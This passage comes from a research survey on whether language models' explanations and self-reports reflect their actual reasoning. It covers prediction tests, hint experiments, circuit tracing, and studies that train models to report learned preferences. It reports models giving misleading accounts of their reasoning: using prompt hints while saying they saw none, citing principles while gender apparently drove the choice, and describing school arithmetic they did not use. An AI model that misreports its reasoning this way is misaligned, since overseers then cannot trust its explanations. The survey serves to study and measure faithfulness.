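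For the Qwen models, the explanations they wrote for the user were more useful than their chains of thought. The chains of thought were about five times as long, which may have made the important facts harder to find.

The size of the gain also depends on the observer. Without explanations, all five observers predicted too often that the model would change its answer. One predicted a change in 35% of the cases where there was none, and explanations reduced this to 18%. The two strongest observers made fewer of these mistakes and gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Some of the measured gain therefore comes from correcting the observer's tendency to predict too many changes.

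Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, included people as observers. They altered yes-or-no questions in several ways. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" People saw GPT-4's answer to the original question, presented as a "robot's" answer, and predicted its answer to the altered one. GPT-4's explanations helped people predict its answers.

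Hong and Roth also used two language models as observers. Explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. However, the observers could apparently decline to guess, and explanations may have helped the weaker one partly by making it answer more often. Without them, it got only 40.5% right on one type of question, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

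The study used older models, and its tests with people used only 50 original questions, so it doesn't show how much explanations help today's users. But it is evidence that explanations can help people, whereas Mayne and colleagues used only language models as observers.

### Could an outsider explain the model just as well?

An explanation might help an observer even if the model has no special information about itself. If a model predicts heart disease in a man with chest pain, any competent writer could guess that the chest pain mattered and would often be right.

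Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gains for the best three models in each family were:

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
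| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, observers predicted a model's answers better from its own explanations than from another model's, even when the other model was stronger. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude emphasised her low pay, junior position, age and education. When the researchers changed her details to give her more years at the company and more education, the two models disagreed. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

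Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The differences are statistically reliable, and one appears even for the Gemma models, which don't write a separate chain of thought that they could consult. But in the table, outsiders' explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so most of what an observer learns from a model's explanation doesn't depend on that privileged knowledge.

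That doesn't make the explanations false, since two models may weigh the same facts in similar ways. But it does mean that an NSG of 35% is mostly evidence that models' behavior is easy to explain, and only weak evidence that they can introspect.

### Explanations that mislead every reader

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted the next answer wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, the lowest rate. The definition doesn't require the observers to have predicted correctly before reading the explanation, so some of these explanations may have left an existing mistake uncorrected rather than caused one.

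In the clearest example, a car can either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing straight would kill four women. The principle still required the car to continue straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

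The men died in both versions, which suggests that gender drove the choice. One pair of versions can't prove this, because the researchers recorded only one answer to each, and a model may answer differently on another attempt. But chance is a less likely explanation when two models from different companies make the same switch.

The researchers estimated how much this kind of randomness matters for one model, the largest Qwen. They ran it many times on each question and calculated how well an observer would do by always predicting its most common answer. That observer would reach an NSG of about 78%, while real observers given the model's explanations reached 36%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the shortfall from a perfect score.

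Explanations were least useful on the driving dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, compared with 43% on the diabetes data. For one Gemma model, the gain on the dilemmas was −30%, so observers would have done better ignoring its explanations.

The other data sets give little support for reading this as a sign that models hide their biases about people. When models judged whether someone had a high income, their explanations misled observers more often if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly struggle to explain how they weigh the facts relevant to the task.

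Other evidence is less reassuring. Siegel and colleagues describe a test of eight leading models on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Gender, race, religion and less obvious features such as fluency in Spanish affected some of the decisions, but the models did not mention them in their explanations.

### Hints that models use without saying so

Researchers can also add something to a prompt that should not affect the answer, as Turpin, Michael and colleagues did in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they showed the models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option (A). In another, they added text suggesting a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the suggestion changed many of the models' answers, but their chains of thought never mentioned it.

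Those models are now old and wrote fairly short chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), these models also often based an answer on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes reasoning models that used a hint in the question but wrote that they saw none.

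Reasoning models may still be an improvement. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a comparison in which three of them were much more faithful than similar models without reasoning training, although it tested only hints in which the user expressed an opinion. How much a model discloses also depends heavily on the hint. In another experiment that *Lie to Me* summarises, DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

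In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hard maths problem and a wrong hint about the answer. They traced which internal features (patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts) influenced which others. They found that the model worked backwards from the suggested answer to find steps that would lead to it, although a reader would have seen what looked like an ordinary calculation.

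Hint tests are becoming less informative as models improve. They measure how often a model discloses a hint that changed its answer, but Mayne and colleagues note that hints change current models' answers less often. With fewer such cases, the disclosure rate is harder to measure. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable tests dedicated to whether the model's reasoning was faithful. In 2026, Mayne and colleagues still describe the tools available to developers as limited, and they propose NSG as one way to address this.

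### A correct sum and a false account of it

Anthropic's researchers also looked at how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two parallel routes that together produce the answer, 95. One estimates the total as somewhere in the low nineties. The other works out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the usual school method (add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens), but the tracing showed that it had done something quite different.

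Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums. Similarly, when engineers train a model on human explanations, it can learn to explain its answers in a way that differs from how it produces them.

The evidence is good but narrow. Tracing a short prompt takes a few hours of human work, captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and may introduce patterns that aren't in the model. The account also concerns sums that the model answers immediately, without writing out steps. If it had written out the carrying first, those steps might have helped produce the answer. In another problem, which involved the square root of 0.64, the researchers found that the model's internal steps did match the ones it wrote.

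Neither the insertion test nor the prediction test would have caught the false account of the addition. An observer who believes that the model carries the 1 will correctly predict its answer of 95, and its answer to every other sum it gets right, even though the model doesn't produce its answers that way.

### How both results can be true

The studies that found useful explanations mostly tested ordinary cases, while the hint studies checked whether explanations mentioned an influence that a good explanation would have to include. A model can do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second.

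Suppose the benefits model decides 950 of 1,000 applications by the six conditions and explains them accurately. It refuses the other 50 because they came from the northern office, but each letter cites one of the conditions. In a prediction test that varies age, savings and contributions, its explanations would score high because they would help in most cases. If researchers changed only the office and looked at the decisions that changed, they would find that none of the explanations mentioned the office. Both measurements would be correct. An auditor who wanted to know whether the letters were generally informative would need the prediction test, and one who suspected discrimination against the north would need the test that changes the office.

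Each test can also miss some influences, however much data is collected. The insertion test can find only influences that someone thinks to add, and a test with isolated conditions has the same limit. The prediction test finds a hidden influence only if it differs between the paired cases. If every pair came from the same office, the office could determine all the answers without lowering the score.

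A model might also write out its reasoning without using it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes between whether a chain of thought contains enough information to reach the answer and whether the model depends on it. To test this dependence, researchers have to change or remove the written steps, as with the running totals for parity.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* summarises several such experiments. Chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model couldn't have solved the problem without them. On other problems, a model may settle on its answer early and keep writing long afterwards. The text then serves more to present reasoning than to work out the answer, even if every sentence in it is true.

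None of the ordinary tests involves a model with an incentive to conceal something. Siegel and colleagues point out that on common-sense questions, an accurate model's real reasons are usually ones people would approve of, so a plausible explanation is likely to be faithful too. Mayne and colleagues leave open how their results relate to models that might try to disguise their reasoning. They also stress that NSG is an average. A developer can use it to compare two models, but a hospital can't rely on it to tell whether a particular explanation is true.

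### People have similar trouble

People also give sincere explanations that leave out what influenced them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment with much the same design as a hint test. Shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings, and they strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

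Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with common-sense theories about what usually causes such behaviour. As evidence, they pointed out that people's accounts of what had influenced them closely resembled the guesses of outsiders who knew only the situation. Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison by swapping explanations between models, and found that explanations from other models did nearly as well as a model's own.

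Claire Petitmengin and colleagues replied in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013) that people can learn more about their own choices if someone helps them. They used a trick from earlier research, in which people choose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenter secretly hands them the other photograph. Most people don't notice and readily explain a choice they never made. But when a trained interviewer first helped them recall in detail how they had chosen, they usually noticed.

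The reply shows that the quality of a self-report depends on how one obtains it. It doesn't overturn the original finding, because remembering a face and what one liked about it is easier than noticing that an item's position on a table affected one's choice. A shopper might have remembered every moment of choosing the stockings without knowing that their position mattered.

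## Can a model state a rule it learned only from examples?

Large language models can sometimes state a rule that they learned only from examples, but they can also follow a rule closely and describe it badly. They have correctly described simple functions, a preference for risk and sets of numerical preferences, although their training data contained no descriptions of these. In one experiment, a model's choices became accurate long before its descriptions did.

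When a model explains an ordinary prediction, it may just repeat what people say about such cases. To prevent this, researchers invent a rule and fine-tune a model on cases with answers that follow it, without ever stating the rule. They then ask for the rule in a new conversation that contains none of the cases. If the model also couldn't guess the rule from common sense, a correct answer must depend on what fine-tuning changed in the network.

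A model could give the right formula for a function without using that formula to calculate, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model has described its own method. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a false account of how it adds.

### Functions and cities

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on 19 simple functions such as $x+14$ and $x/3$ rounded down. Each function had a meaningless six-letter name. In a typical example, a short Python program applied one function to one number, and the model had to predict the output. The researchers then asked the model, in a new conversation, to define each function in Python. It could define most of the simple ones but struggled with functions that both multiply and add.

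A model might write "$x+14$" fairly often regardless of what it had learned. The researchers therefore also asked about the other functions, and found that the model gave this definition more often when asked about the correct one. The model also did well on functions with large constants, such as $x+883$, which it is unlikely to have seen often before.

In another task, the model learned distances between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. City 50337 was Paris, but the examples did not include that name. Across five cities with their names hidden in this way, the fine-tuned models gave the right name 56% of the time.

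Sellars and Brandom would also ask whether the model can draw consequences from what it states. GPT-3.5 could to some extent. It could find the input that gives a certain output, although it was trained only on functions applied forwards, and it could often pick a typical food of the disguised city's country. It did less well when it had to apply one function to the result of another, beating the baseline by only 6% even though it was trained on such combinations of other functions.

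The researchers tested whether the fine-tuned model might recall its training examples when asked about the function and work out the rule on the spot. They put up to 200 examples in the prompt of GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning and asked for an immediate answer. It did worse than the fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning probably did more than store the examples. The fine-tuned model had seen thousands of relevant examples, but increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little difference.

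The made-up names may have helped by giving the model something to attach each rule to. In a version without names, each small group of examples came from one of two functions, and the model had to pick the correct pair of functions from a list. The model beat the baseline but usually failed.

### From tendencies to numerical preferences

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues asked models about their own tendencies. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same tasks. In one of its examples, engineers train a model to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller, certain reward, then ask it, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" Betley and colleagues found that models trained this way could report that they were risk-seeking, although the training data never labelled the options as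 risky or safe.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked for numbers, which give researchers more to check than a one-word answer. They invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth, who buys condos, and Thor, who buys refrigerators. Each chooser's options differed in five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random preference weight between −100 and 100. A positive weight means the chooser wants more of the attribute, and a negative weight means the chooser wants less.

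One chooser was Jason Bourne, who had to pick a central vacuum system. The first two columns of numbers below come from the paper. The ranges and preference weights are invented for illustration:

| Attribute | Option A | Option B | Assumed range | (A − B) ÷ range | Preference weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction (air watts) | 597 | 926 | 500 | −0.658 | −40 | +26.3 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | 30 | +0.10 | +70 | +7.0 |
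| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | 5 | +0.40 | +50 | +20.0 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | 40 | +0.35 | −90 | −31.5 |
| Filtration (percent) | 97 | 95 | 20 | +0.10 | +20 | +2.0 |

The contributions add up to +23.8, so this Bourne chooses A. He likes weak suction, noise and short hoses, which nobody could guess from common sense.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each character, or 5,000 in total. The examples showed the options and the choice but never the preference weights. The researchers then had each model make another 5,000 choices and used logistic regression to recover the weights it was actually using. If $d_i$ is the difference between the options on attribute $i$, divided by its range, the regression assumes that

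$$P(\text{choose A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_1d_1+\beta_2d_2+\dots+\beta_5d_5)}}$$

and looks for the five values of $\beta$ that best fit the model's choices. If the model keeps choosing the shorter hose when the other attributes are similar, $\beta$ for hose reach comes out negative. The recovered weights correlated strongly with the intended ones, at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had largely learned the preferences.

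In separate conversations, the researchers showed each model a pair of options and asked how heavily it was weighing each attribute. It had to answer with five numbers and keep its choice to itself, so it couldn't infer its preferences from a choice it had just written. They did this ten times for each character and averaged the answers:

| Model | Intended and used weights | Reported and used weights | Untrained model's reports and the weights used |
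|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.87 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

The last column shows that ordinary common sense would hardly have helped. Fine-tuning on choices must have changed the reports too.

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights used. The true figure may be higher, because 50 choices per character give only rough estimates of five preference weights, and errors in the estimates lower the correlation. The regression only summarises the choices, so a network that never computed a weighted sum could produce the same five numbers. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models examined themselves. Fine-tuning may have created a tendency to give accurate reports as a side effect. They then trained the models on accurate reports, which made the models' reports more accurate.

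### Accurate choices long before accurate reports

OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4o's weights, so outsiders can't examine its internals. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. They trained an adapter for each model on the choices of 100 characters and tested it throughout training.

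Models of every size learned to choose well, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the preferences they used and the intended ones. Before this training, the reports of all but the smallest model had matched its choices better than chance, probably because common sense guided both. Training replaced the common-sense preferences with random ones, and the reports mostly did not reflect the change. Only the largest model's reports began to match its choices again.

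In the models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, the correlation between reports and choices became negative. Reports based only on common sense should have had a correlation near zero with random preferences, so something else must have made it negative. Atkinson and colleagues can't explain the result.

The researchers then tuned the training settings for the largest model. After about 1,000 training steps, its choices scored 0.82, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with those choices. After 3,000 steps, its choices scored 0.92 and the correlation had risen to 0.83, although the model had never trained on a report. GPT-4o had chosen about as accurately as the 1,000-step version but reported much better, so a model can choose well and still report poorly.

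The delay resembles grokking in the modular addition network, but here the late improvement was on a task the model wasn't trained on.

The researchers tried 15 random combinations of settings and kept the one with the best average of choice and report scores after 2,000 steps. No report served as a training label, but choosing settings this way favored good reports. The result therefore shows that accurate reports can arise from training on choices, but not that they usually do.

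Results on another family, Google's Gemma 4, suggest that models often don't learn to report the rule they follow. In 15 runs with two sizes of model, some of the runs with 31 billion weights reached both a choice score of at least 0.9 and a report score of at least 0.8. In all the other runs with good choices, the report score was 0.3 or lower. The report score either rose with the choice score or stayed low, rather than catching up later. Size seems to help in both families, but the long delay between choosing well and reporting well may be specific to Qwen3.

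All of these reports were immediate. When the researchers let the large Qwen3 model write a chain of thought before reporting, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. It may have been able to work out its preferences step by step when it couldn't report them directly. This result comes from a single run, and nobody has yet shown what the written reasoning contributed.

### Where the network stores the preferences

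To find out what had changed between steps 1,000 and 3,000, the researchers removed parts of the adapter, which makes a small change in each of the model's 64 layers. They removed its changes from the first layer, then from the first two, and so on, testing the model each time. They also did this from the last layer backwards. If removing only a few early layers of the adapter makes a model lose its preferences, those layers must have been important for storing them.

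The version with accurate reports responded to these removals five or six layers earlier than the version with inaccurate ones. Training had apparently moved the preferences to earlier layers.

Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this made the reports accurate. A layer can't use information that only a later layer supplies. Suppose the existing machinery for putting information into words begins in the middle of the network. A preference stored before that point can affect both the choice between A and B and the model's description of the preference, while one stored after it can affect only the choice.

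Removing parts of a finished adapter can't show that early storage causes accurate reports, because both might result from longer training. The researchers therefore controlled where the preferences could go. They returned to the Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights and 40 layers, which had failed to report accurately when they trained every layer, and let training change only some of them:

| Layers that training could change | Reports |
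|---|---|
| All 40 | Inaccurate |
| The first 10, 15 or 20 | Much more accurate |
| Only layers after the first 5, 10 or 15 | Negative correlation with choices |
| Only layers after the first 20, 25, 30 or 35 | Correlation near zero |

Models trained only in the first 10 or more layers still learned to choose fairly well, scoring at least 0.75. A restricted adapter is also smaller, but if its size had been the cause, restricting training to the late layers should have helped too. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, although it doesn't identify the mechanism that is supposed to read the preferences.

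Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found something similar in an earlier experiment on functions, reported in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They trained a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights on outputs of $3x+2$. The model almost never described the function correctly when it had an adapter in every layer. It often did with an adapter in a single early layer, but one in a single late layer helped little. For the preference between risk and safety, the middle layers worked best, so the best layer for the adapter seems to depend on the kind of rule.

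### Do choices and reports use the same parts?

Training could produce an accurate report by coincidence if separate parts of the network produce the choices and the reports, as in the four-applicant example. Atkinson and colleagues call a report grounded if it has the same internal cause as the behaviour it describes, and they tried to measure this.

They froze the large model at steps 1,000 and 3,000. They added a small new adapter to each version and trained it on the choices of one new character. They made 32 such pairs of adapters, using the same character and data within each pair. All 64 adapters led to good choices, but only those on the later version led to accurate reports.

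The researchers then estimated how much each component of a small adapter contributed to the model's output. They increased the adapter's strength from zero to full in seven steps and used gradients to calculate each component's share of the change. They did this once for choices and once for reports, then compared the two lists of scores by cosine similarity. A similarity of 1 means the same components matter in the same proportions, and 0 means the lists are unrelated.

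The average similarity was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. In the first group, the most important components for both reports and choices were in layer 38. In the second group, reports still depended most on layer 38, but choices depended most on layer 49.

These scores are estimates, so the researchers tested them by switching off every component except those that mattered most for one task, then measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the *other* task remained. Models with inaccurate reports needed 8 to 12 times as many components as models with accurate reports to preserve the same share of the effect.

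The measure could be useful for auditing because it doesn't require anyone to understand the report. It would work even if the model reported its preferences in an unfamiliar code. But the scores of the two groups overlap, so a low score is weak evidence about a single model. A report that is accurate but not grounded would also get a low score.

Another weakness of the comparison is that every accurate model was built on the version from step 3,000 and every inaccurate one on the version from step 1,000, so any other difference between those versions might explain the gap. Comparing reports within one version controls for this better. The step-1,000 model reported some characters' preferences much better than others', but across the 100 characters, the accuracy of its reports correlated only weakly with the similarity score (about 0.2, with an uncertainty range that almost reached zero).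 The score therefore distinguishes the two groups of models well but barely distinguishes the same model's good reports from its bad ones.

### A single direction for behaviour and self-description

There is a simpler explanation for why fine-tuned models can describe themselves. Suppose a model already represents the general idea of risk as a direction in its activations. Training on risky choices may just push the activations in that direction, whatever the prompt. The model then picks risky options, and when someone asks whether it prefers risk or safety, the same push makes "risk" the more likely answer without the model needing to examine anything about itself.

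Wang and colleagues found good evidence for this. They trained an adapter in one layer on either risky or safe choices, and recorded what it added to the activations at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly always pointed along the same line, so the adapter was in effect adding one fixed vector, whatever the text was about. When the researchers replaced the adapter with a single trained vector, the model still described its attitude to risk correctly.

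The vector from safe training also had a recognisable meaning. The ten words closest to it included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages. (The tenth was "clarinet".)

Bozoukov and colleagues extended this to models trained to write insecure code and to models trained to manipulate a person into saying a particular word. They used the smallest possible adapter of the standard kind, which changes a layer's output from $Wx$ to

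$$Wx + c\,B(Ax)$$

Here $c$ is a fixed number, $B$ is a single vector, and $Ax$ is one number that depends on the input. The adapter can therefore push the activations only along $B$, though by varying amounts. With this adapter in one layer, the model described itself correctly in 100% of answers about risk and 85% of answers about code. With a much larger adapter in every layer, the figures were 100% and 82%. On the manipulation task, the smallest adapter did somewhat worse than the larger one.

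The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated. Adding the risk vector to a model rarely made it describe its code as insecure, and adding the code vector rarely made it describe itself as risk-seeking. If the models had a general ability to observe themselves, we might expect the two vectors to have something in common, so this also favours the simpler account.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights to begin or continue its answers with arbitrary words. Without further training, the model became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?" The researchers had limited its vocabulary to the 50 possible words, so the habit of producing a particular word may have been enough to answer the question.

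The account fits functions and cities less well. For these, Wang and colleagues had to add the vector only where the made-up name appeared, and they needed a different vector for each name. Retraining from a different starting point also produced a noticeably different vector each time, so no single direction means $3x+2$. The 100 characters would also need separate vectors, since no single vector could make Macbeth and Thor each weigh five attributes in their own way.

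The large Qwen3 model also shows that behaviour can change without a matching change in self-description. At step 1,000, the model's choices had changed far more than its reports. This is consistent with the simple account if only some directions affect both choices and reports, and training sometimes finds a direction that changes only the choices. The layer experiments suggest that such directions tend to be in the later layers.

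A report that works this way would still count as grounded in Atkinson and colleagues' sense, because one cause produces both the choice and the description. But it would be unreliable if the choice later changed and the description didn't. Suppose engineers trained only the late layers of a risk-seeking model to choose safely. If the model monitored its own choices, it would now describe itself as cautious. On the simple account, the earlier push towards risk would remain, and the model would still describe itself as a risk-taker. Nobody in these studies ran exactly this test, but the smaller Qwen3 models came close to it when training changed their choices without a matching change in their reports.

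### Which information a model can put into words

The layer experiments assume that a network can hold information in a form that guides its behaviour but that it can't report. Gurnee and colleagues studied this directly in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), mostly using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They didn't fine-tune the model on a hidden rule, so their results are relevant to the mechanism but don't measure how often models can state such rules.

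For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the activations there would affect the activations in the final layer, at the same word or any later one. They averaged this over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell=\text{average of }\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the step that turns final activations into words gives one direction for each word in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "soccer" generally makes the model more likely to say "soccer", now or later. If a few of these directions can reproduce part of an activation, the researchers treat that part as sayable.

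That part is small. They recorded the activations for many concepts and found that typically only 6–7% of the variation in a concept's vector lay in the sayable part. To see which part controls reports, they asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped in part of the vector for another item:

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's five likeliest answers |
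|---|---|
| The direction for the word itself | 88% |
| The sayable part of the concept's vector | 59% |
| The rest of the vector | 5% |

Even the 5% depended on the sayable part. When the researchers prevented the rest of the vector from influencing it, the effect disappeared.

Two further experiments show that a model can use information without drawing on the sayable part. In the first, the model continued a text with lines of about the same length. It broke the lines in the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the sayable part. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number words appeared there, and the model answered "46". Replacing numbers in the forties there with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but not where the model broke its lines.

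In the second, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named French as the language of the passage, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the text, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

A model's preferences could similarly guide its choices without the model being able to report them. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the sayable part is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers and turns into the next word of the output in the last few. This fits the idea that information must reach the right layers at the right time, but it doesn't confirm that the preferences in Qwen3 arrived too late. The misplaced preferences mattered most in layer 49 of 64, about three-quarters of the way through. In one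 arithmetic problem, another Claude model's intermediate results were still becoming sayable at that depth.

The basic method also looks for concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment. It can find "cautious" or "forty" but is poorly suited to a preference such as "−90 for hose reach", so it can't yet show whether models become able to state that kind of rule as the reports improve.

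## Can a model be trained to report its own reasons accurately?

Training can make a model's reports about itself much more accurate, at least for the kinds of facts that the training covers. In one experiment, training on 50 examples of correct reports raised the correlation between a model's reported and actual preferences from 0.54 to 0.74. Some of the improvement carries over to related questions, but the gain usually shrinks as the questions become less like those in training.

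### Labels computed from the model

When engineers train a model on human explanations, the label is what a person would say about the case. The researchers in this section instead work out the label from the model itself. If the benefits model refuses the 63-year-old man because of his savings, the correct report gives his savings as the reason, even if a human expert would have mentioned his age. For a model that had learned only the age rule, the correct report about the same man would give his age.

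Let $T(M,q)$ be the answer that the researchers' measurements give to a question $q$ about a model $M$. The loss, much as Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, write it, is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p\big(T(M,q)\mid q\big)\big]$$

This is the usual cross-entropy, averaged over many questions. Only the source of the label is new. Researchers have used four main sources:

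| Source of the correct report | Example |
|---|---|
| Preferences that researchers gave the model | "Hose reach: −90" |
| Measurements inside the network | "This feature responds to city names." |
| Changes to the input | "The word 'secretly' changed my answer." |
| Behaviour that researchers trained into the model | "I add mistakes when someone asks me to fix spelling." |

### Preferences that researchers chose

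Plunkett and colleagues had already fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 characters with random preferences. In a second experiment, they trained the same models to report those preferences. Each example asked how heavily a character weighed the five attributes of an option, and the label was the five weights they had assigned. They trained on 50 characters and tested on the other 50, then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

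A third experiment tested preferences that nobody had trained into the models. The researchers used 100 new characters and had each model make 100 choices for each of them, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. As before, they estimated the preferences behind these choices by regression. They then compared these estimates with the models' reports before and after report training on all 100 original characters.

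| Preferences | Model | Correlation before report training | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From fine-tuning | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| From fine-tuning | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Already in the model | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Already in the model | GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

After training, GPT-4o's reports about preferences it learned from fine-tuning account for about 55% of the variation in the weights it gave to different factors, up from 29%. The best result researchers have found for people on similar tasks is about 64%, a correlation of about 0.80.

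The second experiment is good evidence that the models drew on information about themselves. The preferences were random, so learning that Macbeth likes low ceilings wouldn't help a model guess what Thor wants in a refrigerator. The training can't have supplied the answers for the test characters, so it must have helped the models report what they had learned from the choices.

The third experiment is closer to what an engineer would want, because most of a model's preferences don't come from a list of random numbers. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. A model's existing preferences mostly follow common sense, and the training might have taught it to express common sense in more consistent numbers. One could check this by training a different model in the same way and seeing whether it reports GPT-4o's preferences equally well. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the training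 helps with anything besides weighing attributes.

### Measurements inside the network

Li and colleagues asked about the network's internal workings. They kept the model under study fixed and trained a separate explainer, which could start as a copy of that model or as a different model. The explainer learned to answer three kinds of question:

- **What does this feature respond to?** If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The researchers insert the feature's vector into the explainer's input, where the code for a word would normally go, and ask what it means.
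- **What would happen if we swapped these activations?** The model completes "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer must predict whether the answer changes, and to what.
- **What would happen without this hint?** The model answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer must predict its answer without the hint.

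For the features, the labels came from Neuronpedia, a public database of descriptions that language models wrote after seeing texts that activate each feature. Another language model judged how closely the explainer's descriptions matched these labels. In a harder test, the explainers described complete activations, which they had not seen in training. A model then used each description to predict where in a text the same pattern would be strong, and the score was the correlation with the truth, multiplied by 100. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

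| Explainer | Features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Its chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Nearest feature's description | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training (best of five) | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The "nearest feature" row comes from a program that finds the most similar feature in the training set and copies its description. The trained copy of Llama easily beat this program, so the model had learned more than a list of descriptions.

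Li and colleagues tested whether a model trained to explain itself does so better than other models trained to explain it. It did better than an unrelated model and a larger one, but closely related models explained it about as well. When they repeated the test with Gemma 2 9B, the chat version explained the model much better than the model explained itself (57.1 against 43.5).

Having similar activations seems to be what matters. Llama 3 8B's activations are almost the same as Llama 3.1 8B's, while Qwen's are nearly unrelated to them. The larger Llama's feature score rose from 63.9 to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations. An auditor might therefore get the best explanations from a more capable related model rather than from the model being audited.

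For the other two kinds of question, the model under study was Qwen3 8B. A prediction counted as correct only if it got both the change and the new answer right:

| Explainer | Swapped activations | Removed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Removing the hint changed the answer in about two-thirds of the test cases, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Training largely corrected this.

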